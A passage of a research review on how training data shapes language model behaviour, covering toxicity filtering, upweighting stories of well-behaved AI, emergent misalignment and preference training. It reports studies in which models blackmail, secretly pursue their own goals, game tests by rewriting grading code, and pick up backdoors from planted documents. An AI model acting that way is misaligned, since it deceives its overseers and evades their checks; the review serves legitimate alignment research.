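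Xu and colleagues tested the consequences on a version of GPT-2. One method fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments, and the others changed how it generated text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One of the generation methods raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, a variety closer to the standard language, but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Before treatment, perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English. With another method, whose strength was adjustable, it was nearly 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

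Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern when they filtered pretraining data, which none of these methods does. Their strictest filter removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, leaving 22% of C4. Loss rose for all kinds of text, but more for African American English than for White-aligned English. The original model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well (a loss of 3.414 and 3.412), but the model trained on filtered data predicted text about the women less well. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

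The same errors distort measurements of success. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's text that scored above 0.5. Human raters judged most high-scoring text from heavily detoxified models to be harmless. Filtering still reduced abuse as judged by humans. But once output is mostly clean, a further fall in the automatic score may only mean that the model has stopped mentioning certain groups of people.

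### Marking good and bad text

Labels can separate abuse from the rest of the corpus without removing it. In the main toxicity experiment in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a classifier scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Each sentence received a "good" or "bad" marker, and models with 124 million parameters learned to predict the text and the markers together. When the researchers started the model with the "good" marker, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same data without markers.

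Frequency matching alone can explain a fall of this size. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 sentences are toxic and the classifier marks 180 of them as bad. That leaves 20 toxic sentences among the 9,820 marked as good, or about 0.2%. A model that matches frequencies after the "good" marker will produce toxic sentences about 0.2% of the time, instead of 2%. The markers create a context in which abuse is rare, without teaching the model to avoid abuse in general. Labels for reliable sources can likewise create a context in which false statements are rare.

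By this arithmetic, deleting the 180 sentences would work equally well. But filtering reduced toxicity less than markers did, and the filtered models did worse on tests of general ability. Korbak and colleagues marked individual sentences but filtered whole documents by their average score. A toxic sentence in a mild document could therefore pass the filter but still receive a "bad" marker, which may account for some of the difference.

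They also tested a loss that directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, a version of which SafeCoder later used for insecure code. Models trained with it were the hardest to prompt into producing abusive text, but they became much less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage.

Markers reduced toxicity more when they were used throughout pretraining than when they were added only after the first half or the first nine-tenths of the data. The models that got markers later also trained on fewer marked examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more examples. The markers didn't remove the models' ability to write abuse. When another model searched for provocative prompts over ten rounds, the toxicity of the answers kept rising.

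Labels in ordinary language can work too. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reports that adding a numerical toxicity score to the text reduced the probability of toxic output by 54%, and adding a sentence stating whether the text is toxic reduced it by 61%. When Li and colleagues tried both on OLMo-1B, toxicity fell to 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen but hardly changed on RealToxicityPrompts (28.3 and 30.1, against 31.2 without labels). These models were apparently trained without added 4chan posts, so there would have been little abuse to label.

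*IF-GUIDE* (2025) is a compromise between labelling toxic text and removing it. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training, but still uses the rest of each document. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with an untreated model.

### Rewriting, refusals and tags

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined removal with several kinds of replacement. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. They mainly measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or hacking. Complying with these requests is a different practice from writing insults, and a polite answer can still count as compliance.

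All the models went through instruction tuning that included refusals of harmful requests, and afterwards they all refused nearly everything. Fine-tuning them on school mathematics problems then undid much of this safety training and revealed large differences between the models.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
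| Plus rewritten versions of documents scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts about why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on harmful text, with generation that avoids the tag | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is possible, but the increase is only five points, and the deliberately strict filter also discarded harmless documents.

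The rewritten documents kept the information but changed its framing. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The later additions differ because they supply examples of the desired behaviour. Dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request raise the frequency of refusals in exactly that context. The fall from 33.6% to 20.0% is therefore good evidence for upweighting good responses, but not for exposing models to harmful text.

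The tags resemble Korbak and colleagues' markers. The researchers inserted a special token at random places in harmful documents, making up 5% of their length. During generation, the model drops the half of its candidate continuations that are most likely to lead to the tag. After the mathematics training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests when the researchers had used tags only in instruction tuning, and about 8% when they had used them since pretraining. General ability hardly changed, and the versions without tags averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on benchmarks.

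### Removal or labelled exposure

For a base model that people use without markers or steering, the evidence favours removing toxic text. Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues both reduced toxic output by filtering, and Li and colleagues increased it by adding 4chan posts. The case for including toxic text depends on what is done after pretraining. After DPO or steering, the models trained on some 4chan posts were less toxic than the one trained on none. Korbak and colleagues' labelled model had to start its output from the "good" marker.

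These results don't conflict, because toxic text has opposite effects on the output before and after such interventions. The same OLMo-1B models were more toxic than the clean model before DPO and less toxic after it. Korbak and colleagues argue against letting a model learn to imitate abuse and then training it to stop, which seems to apply to unlabelled 4chan posts. However, their experiment compared late labels with early labels, and did not put a filtered model through the same later training. Maini and colleagues come closest to that comparison, and their filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one, though on harmful requests rather than abuse.

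All the models in these pretraining experiments had fewer than two billion parameters, so the best policy for a large commercial model remains uncertain. A direct test would train models on filtered, unlabelled and labelled versions of one corpus, give them the same post-training, and have people rate their output.

Labels would not remove the bias against dialects. A classifier that mistakes African American English for abuse will label it as bad, and a model asked for good text will then avoid it. But a model trained on the labelled text has still trained on the dialect, so it should understand people who use it better than a model trained without it.

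## Accounts of misbehaving AI: what repeating or adding documents does

Developers can upweight a better practice in the training text, rather than remove a bad one, by repeating chosen texts, sampling them more often or adding new ones like them. A little extra text can greatly change how common a practice is within one context. Suppose a corpus of a million documents includes 100 stories in which an AI system learns that it will be shut down, and the system accepts this in 10 of them. Repeating those 10 until each appears ten times raises the share of stories with acceptance from 10% to 53% (100 of 190) and enlarges the corpus by less than 0.01%.

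Web text contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text and told that it is an AI may behave like those systems. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned, meaning that it conflicts with what developers and users want.

### Adding good examples and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the main corpus, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. They trained two others on the ordinary text plus about 1% new documents, written by other language models, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's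 documents and the aligned action in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. One question asks an AI designing its successor whether to build in the developers' goals or secretly build in its own. About two-thirds of the questions came from articles and similar sources, and the added documents described situations like those in these questions. The rest came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

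| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% |

Adding good examples lowered the base model's rate on the article questions by about 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for filtering. Doing both helped the base model a little more, but that advantage disappeared after post-training.

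The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering, because the keyword filter removed favourable and neutral accounts of AI along with the unfavourable ones. The good examples were also written with the test in mind. The textbook questions partly check for this, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dilemmas. Other added stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well.

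Adding bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points to 51%, but a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so this rate may show only that the model had no preference. When Tice and colleagues instead added the bad examples in a short final stage of training, the rate reached 73.5%, a clear preference for the misaligned action. Adding good examples at that stage lowered the rate to 0.9%.

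These late additions contained less than a tenth as much new text as the original ones but made up half of the final stage. That high share might explain their stronger effect, although bad examples added only during midtraining, the last 9% or so of base-model training, raised the rate to 67.2% while making up just 1% of the text at that stage. The model that had trained on bad examples from the start got the same midtraining documents and ended at 50.8%. More bad examples therefore led to less misconduct, and the researchers have no clear explanation. They trained only one model per condition, so some of this may be chance.

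### What survived post-training

Every model was post-trained on the same data, with instruction tuning followed by DPO. This shrank the gap between the model trained on good examples and the one trained on ordinary text from about 36 points to 22. The model trained on bad examples throughout ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, much as DPO had worked best on models trained on some 4chan posts. This did not happen when the bad examples came late, and those models still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training.

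The benefit of the good examples also looks smaller when compared with other models. OLMo 3 7B, a model of about the same size trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action on 15.2% of the article questions. Its training was longer and included reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out. More thorough ordinary training may achieve much of what the added documents did.

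*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The OpenAI researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

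On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On five of seven tests of chat behaviour, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. The copy trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail someone, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy with no added documents on every chat test. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

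If the models were matching the frequency of good and bad conduct, the two sets of documents should have had opposite effects. OpenAI suggests that both may have made the subject more salient, which helped later training teach good behaviour. The experiment used only one kind of document, so it doesn't show that upweighting fails in general.

Anthropic, another AI developer, got better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values the company wants its models to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. They report that improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. The two companies' models, documents and tests all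 differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the better results.

The content of good examples can matter as much as their number. Kutasov and colleagues also fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation to misbehave. This lowered the rate of misconduct in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its reasons and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Every transcript in both sets showed the good action, so its frequency can't explain the difference.

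### Describing reward hacking without demonstrating it

Reward hacking means gaming a test instead of doing the task, for example by changing a program's grading code to always report success. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents that discuss reward hacking, but don't demonstrate it, would make the model do it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). They wrote one set of documents claiming that Claude often games its tests and another claiming that it never does.

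Their largest model gamed 4.7% of invented tasks before this training, 9.1% after the first set of documents and 3.5% after the second. A separate model from Anthropic's Haiku line showed the same pattern, but the first set had no such effect in one of the other models. Many of the tasks had vague criteria, such as whether an answer used pretentious language, so the rates include some fairly innocent behaviour. Blatant cheating was much rarer. After a little further training on answer format alone, the Haiku model that had trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

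Frequency matching would predict that the model produces more descriptions of Claude gaming tests, but it doesn't directly predict whether the model will game one itself. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, so the model had to connect a claim about Claude with its own next action.

More realistic post-training removed the increase in test overwriting and nearly all of the increase in deception. Slight increases in subtler kinds of reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues applied instruction tuning and reinforcement learning separately, and expect that using both in sequence would remove more.

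Later work examined how descriptions interact with demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of effect and then tried to make it fail.

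Researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 sample assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest one later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the sample assignments (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

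The 164 examples that outweighed 190 million tokens of documents were the only sample assignments in which price and charter disagreed, and all of them favoured the cheaper crew. The documents did help with rules that the sample assignments never covered, raising compliance from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that demonstrated those rules with ones that only described them. They ran most conditions only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

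### Whether share or absolute count matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a small number of planted documents could teach a model an unwanted response to a particular phrase. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text. The planted documents were therefore no less effective when they made up a much smaller share of the corpus.

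This looks like a failure of frequency matching, but only if frequency means a share of the whole corpus. If k planted documents follow a phrase with the unwanted response and n ordinary documents follow it with something else, the response has a conditional frequency of

k / (k + n).

If a phrase occurs only in the planted documents, n is zero and the conditional frequency is 100%. If it also occurs in 200,000 ordinary documents, 200 planted ones would give a conditional frequency of only 0.1%. Adding ordinary text without the phrase changes neither percentage.

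Souly and colleagues found that planting too few documents had no effect, even though the conditional frequency would be 100% with just one. A model needs enough exposures to learn an association, just as it rarely recalls a fact that appears in only a handful of documents.

The number of planted documents needed also depends on what the model has to learn. The planted responses above were simple. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports, based on single training runs, that a more complicated response barely appeared even with tens of thousands of planted documents. Further training on ordinary text can also weaken a planted response.

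Adding ordinary examples can make an unusual habit stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on 600 requests from a user called Michael to name a bird, each answered with a name that had gone out of use since the 1830s. Earlier work had found that such data can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Here, that happened in at most 10% of answers to Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from users with other names, answered with bird names still in use. The old-fashioned examples were now only 3% of the data, but the rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another, while staying low for other users.

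Training data with only the old names does not show whether they go with Michael or with questions about birds. Adding the modern names shows that the old ones go with Michael, because the task is the same and only the user differs. The number of old names still matters, since 100 of them in a data set of the same total size produced a rate of only 7.7%. But old names made up 100% of the answers to Michael both before and after the addition, so even the conditional frequency in the training data does not predict how far a habit will spread to new questions.

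### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on the bird names made models express 19th-century attitudes that appeared nowhere in the data. A more troubling version is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming.

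*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rates as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the same fine-tuning made both models less aligned, and also two large open models, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

The amount of insecure code in the fine-tuning data might predict how often a model will write more of it, but a similar count can't predict how often the model will praise dictators, because the data contained no such praise. In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user had asked for it as material for a security course. This second control kept the number of flaws the same and changed only the apparent reason for writing them.

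A common explanation, similar to Joshi and colleagues' account of personas, is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate malicious authors, among others. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program without warning is probably malicious, so training on such examples makes the model write more like a malicious author on every subject. But a teacher who supplies flawed code on request is no more likely to be malicious than anyone else.

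A simplified calculation shows why the framing could matter so much. Suppose 1% of authors are malicious and hide a flaw in 90% of the programs people ask them for, while other authors leave one in 5%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds that its author is malicious by 90/5, or 18. Three flawed programs by the same author raise the probability from 1% to 98%. If a teacher asks for a flawed example, both kinds of author supply one equally often, so the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, and the models misbehaved far less than 98% of the time.

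There is good evidence that something like a persona is involved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern in a model's internal state that existed before the fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misconduct rates of up to 45.4%. This shows that the pattern can cause the behaviour, but not which pretraining documents created it. It is also unclear why a model doesn't learn only to write insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad change is more stable and achieves a lower loss than the narrow one.

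*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched text written by people for the source of the persona. Fine-tuning on the documents it found did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. The model may treat an answer as an example of how it should behave and a document as information about the world. That would also help explain why a few sample assignments outweighed many documents about the charter.

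### Misconduct that returns in familiar contexts

Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI does not seem to protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and all the models became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on those accounts.

Later training on good answers appears to work better, but it can hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when the prompt contained instructions about coding, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes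 a similar result from Anthropic, in which further training corrected a reward-hacking model's behaviour in chat but not in programming.

When training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour, as in the security course, a model can also learn to misbehave when it sees that request. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed a test, each given after an instruction saying that only passing the test mattered. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before. When four-fifths of the examples were honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. The increase appeared only when the test-passing instruction was present, so an evaluation without it would have missed the change.

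Checking each example for bad behaviour is not enough to prevent misalignment either. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was acceptable in its own setting, but the models also behaved that way in settings where it was inappropriate. Misaligned responses to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%.

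## Preference training and the most typical answer

The experiments on misbehaving AI mostly changed the texts or examples that a model learned to imitate. In preference training, raters, who may be people or other models, instead choose between two answers. This can make a majority practice nearly universal or a rare practice the usual one, and the same formula describes both effects.

### The formula for preference training

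Each answer has a reward r, a number that is higher when raters like the answer more. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a rater chooses answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%.

A model trained only to raise the reward could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. The ideal result of this training is

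π(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where p is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, π is the trained model's probability, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO skips the step of building a separate reward model but aims at the same result.

For any two answers, Z(x) cancels out:

π(A)/π(B) = p(A)/p(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Preference training multiplies the model's earlier odds of giving one answer over another by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a difference of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. If raters have no preference between the two answers, the odds don't change.

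Preference training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, so p may already differ from the frequencies in the pretraining text. Real training also doesn't fully reach the ideal result. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### Familiar text as a tie-breaker

Raters may like an answer partly because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, represent this bias by adding α log p(y|x) to the reward, since a base model gives high probabilities to text that is typical of its corpus. With this addition, the formula becomes

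π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r′(x, y)/β),

where r′ is the reward without the bias, and ∝ means "proportional to".

If two answers are equally good, their relative probability depends only on the power of p. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. A 60–40 split then becomes about 92–8, because 1.5 to the power of 6 is 11.4. Lowering the temperature to 1/6 would have the same effect on a choice between two single tokens, but preference training changes the model itself and applies to whole answers. Like a low temperature, it favours a practice with one standard wording over one with many.

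To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that raters had scored for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. In four more data sets, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

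This is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be more typical, but weaker evidence that raters prefer them *because* they are typical. A clear answer may be both more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one with the same facts. In one of the four additional data sets, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would give an exponent of only 1.057, which would shift a 60–40 split by less than one percentage point. The exponent reaches 6.7 only for single-token answers. By this arithmetic, the measured bias could strongly affect one-word answers but is probably too weak to explain a loss of variety in poems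 and stories by itself.

### When variety disappears

Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse", after the mode, or most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with published versions from each stage of training. They asked each version for several poems with the same opening and measured how much the poems differed in meaning, on a scale up to 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

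More than half of the base model's variety had disappeared before preference training began, so a bias in the preference data can explain only the later drop. But in research described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it. After post-training, all of a model's answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. On a factual question, that could be an improvement if the shared answer is true.

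Instruction tuning probably has no fixed effect on how varied a model's output is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave output less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the data set. It can also bring variety closer to the target, whether the model started out too varied or not varied enough. Frequency matching predicts roughly this, because a model tuned on a narrow set of examples should produce narrower output than one tuned on a broad set.

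The most typical answer may also come from post-training data rather than the pretraining corpus. Some models keep writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Gemma models similarly repeat the name Elara. When Zhang and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", three opened with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. Few real people have that name, so a preference for what is common in ordinary text is unlikely to explain the repetition.

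### Different models, similar answers

If two base models were trained on similar text, sharpening their probabilities should also make them agree more. Suppose both models give one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Their answers will match 52% of the time. If preference training shifts both models to 92% and 8%, their answers will match 85% of the time.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. A score near 1 means that two answers are almost the same, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases,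 such as "with bold, eye-catching", in their descriptions of a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that randomly paired answers are a poor baseline, because two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format even when their ideas have nothing in common. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

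In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models, and weaving in only 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

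A rate of 80% or 90% may not be an exaggeration, because "time is a river" is also a very common metaphor in human writing. Neither study compared the models' answers with a matched set from people. Without that comparison, or a count from the training text, we cannot tell how much of the 80% comes from sharpening and how much from frequency matching. Giving the same request to each model's base version would help to separate the two.

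### Asking for several answers

Some of the variety that models lose in preference training seems to be recoverable through prompting. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. In creative writing, it made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. The DPO version of Tulu 3 scored about 30% for variety with this prompt, compared with 10.8% without it.

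A plain list gives much of the same benefit. The table shows how many of the acceptable answers models found in 100 attempts at questions such as "Name a US state". It also shows people's ratings of how dissimilar pairs of jokes, stories and poems were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Acceptable answers found | Jokes | Stories | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% | 1.83 | 2.74 | 1.90 |
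| A list of answers | 64% | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.07 |
| A list with probabilities | 67% | 3.01 | 3.06 | 2.39 |

For questions with short answers, nearly all the gain comes from the list. Some of it is automatic, because a model that writes 20 states in one list will seldom write California twice. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that adding probabilities worked about as well as just asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. The probabilities seem to matter more for stories and poems.

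Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities match frequencies in pretraining text. They counted how often each US state's name appears in RedPajama and had two models list all the states with a probability for each. The KL divergence between the stated probabilities and the counts was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, where zero is a perfect match. Giving every state the same probability would have scored 0.44. The models may have remembered how often each name appears, but they could also have estimated it from population or fame. RedPajama is only a substitute for the models' actual training data.

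*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models can describe a distribution of answers but cannot produce answers at the frequencies they describe. One prompt in the study tells a model that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target, and asks it to do better.

### Reusing common grammatical rules

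If post-training favours typical text, the effect might extend to grammar. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, compared eight base models from the Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model had taken over one speaker's part in written dialogues. For 1,901 replies per model, Eberstadt checked which grammatical rules from the other speaker's last turn the reply reused. One such rule builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

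All eight tuned models reused more rules than their base versions, and the increase was larger for more frequent rules (an interaction coefficient of 0.153 on a logarithmic scale). Tuning multiplied the odds of reuse by an estimated 1.56 for a rule of average frequency and by about 2.2 for one ten times as common.

The length and complexity of the replies offer a simpler explanation for this than exaggeration of common practices. Tuned models wrote replies with more grammatical structure, which created more chances to repeat a rule. Their replies also overlapped more with unrelated turns from other conversations. When Eberstadt compared replies that used the same number of rules, tuning instead lowered the odds of reuse by 40%. The larger increase for frequent rules comes from the analysis without this control, and longer replies would naturally add common rules first.

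Eberstadt counted frequencies in dialogues from English-learning websites, not in any model's pretraining data. The study also compares only base and finished models, so it can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. It is therefore weak evidence that preference training makes common grammar more common.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Sharpening should also damage calibration. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 70%, and such answers are right 70% of the time. With an exponent of 6 and only one alternative, sharpening raises the probability to 99.4%, but such answers are still right only 70% of the time.

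OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. It plots the probability that the model gave to each option in a set of multiple-choice questions against how often that option was correct. For the base model, the points lie close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. After post-training, they clearly depart from it. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so post-training had changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

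More recent measurements mostly agree. Besides the Mistral models, Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemini and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Calibration varied widely among the post-trained versions, so the damage isn't the same in every model. On some tasks, tuning even improves calibration.

These results fit the formula but don't establish that familiarity is the cause. Raters who like confident answers could produce the same pattern, and so could rewarding correct answers regardless of the model's confidence.

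### Making a rare practice the usual one

Suppose an unsafe way of writing a piece of code outnumbers the safe way 19 to 1. To make the safe way more likely, training must multiply its odds by more than 19, which requires a reward advantage above β ln 19, or about 0.29 at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would need to choose the safe version in only 57% of comparisons. Even at 999 to 1, 67% would be enough.

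This works only where raters notice the difference or tests detect it. If both programs look equally good and pass the same tests, they earn the same reward, and the unsafe version remains 19 times as likely as the safe one. If raters also prefer familiar text, that ratio grows.

The table gives the ideal result at β = 0.1 for raters who always choose the safe version when they notice the difference. When they don't notice, they either choose at random or favour familiar text with α = 0.5, in which case they choose the common, unsafe version 81% of the time.

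| Comparisons in which raters notice | Final share of safe code, random choice otherwise | Final share of safe code, familiar choice otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 28% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 75% | 0.01% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 70% |

Real training would give less extreme results. But raters who catch 20% of flaws could still make safe code either the norm or rare, depending on how they choose when they miss a flaw.

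This may be why post-training has affected some practices more than others. DPO greatly reduced abuse in the models trained on some 4chan posts, and almost anyone can recognize an insult. Ordinary instruction tuning did little to improve code security, where flaws such as a missing overflow guard are much harder to spot. However, a shift can occur without a deliberate preference, and nobody has shown that raters wanted the extra female characters in OLMo 3's stories.

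Popular misconceptions are a fairly clear case of preference training reversing a model's tendency to give the most typical answer. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, where the false answers are, in OpenAI's words, "statistically appealing". It did much better after reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained the test questions, so some of the improvement may be memorization.

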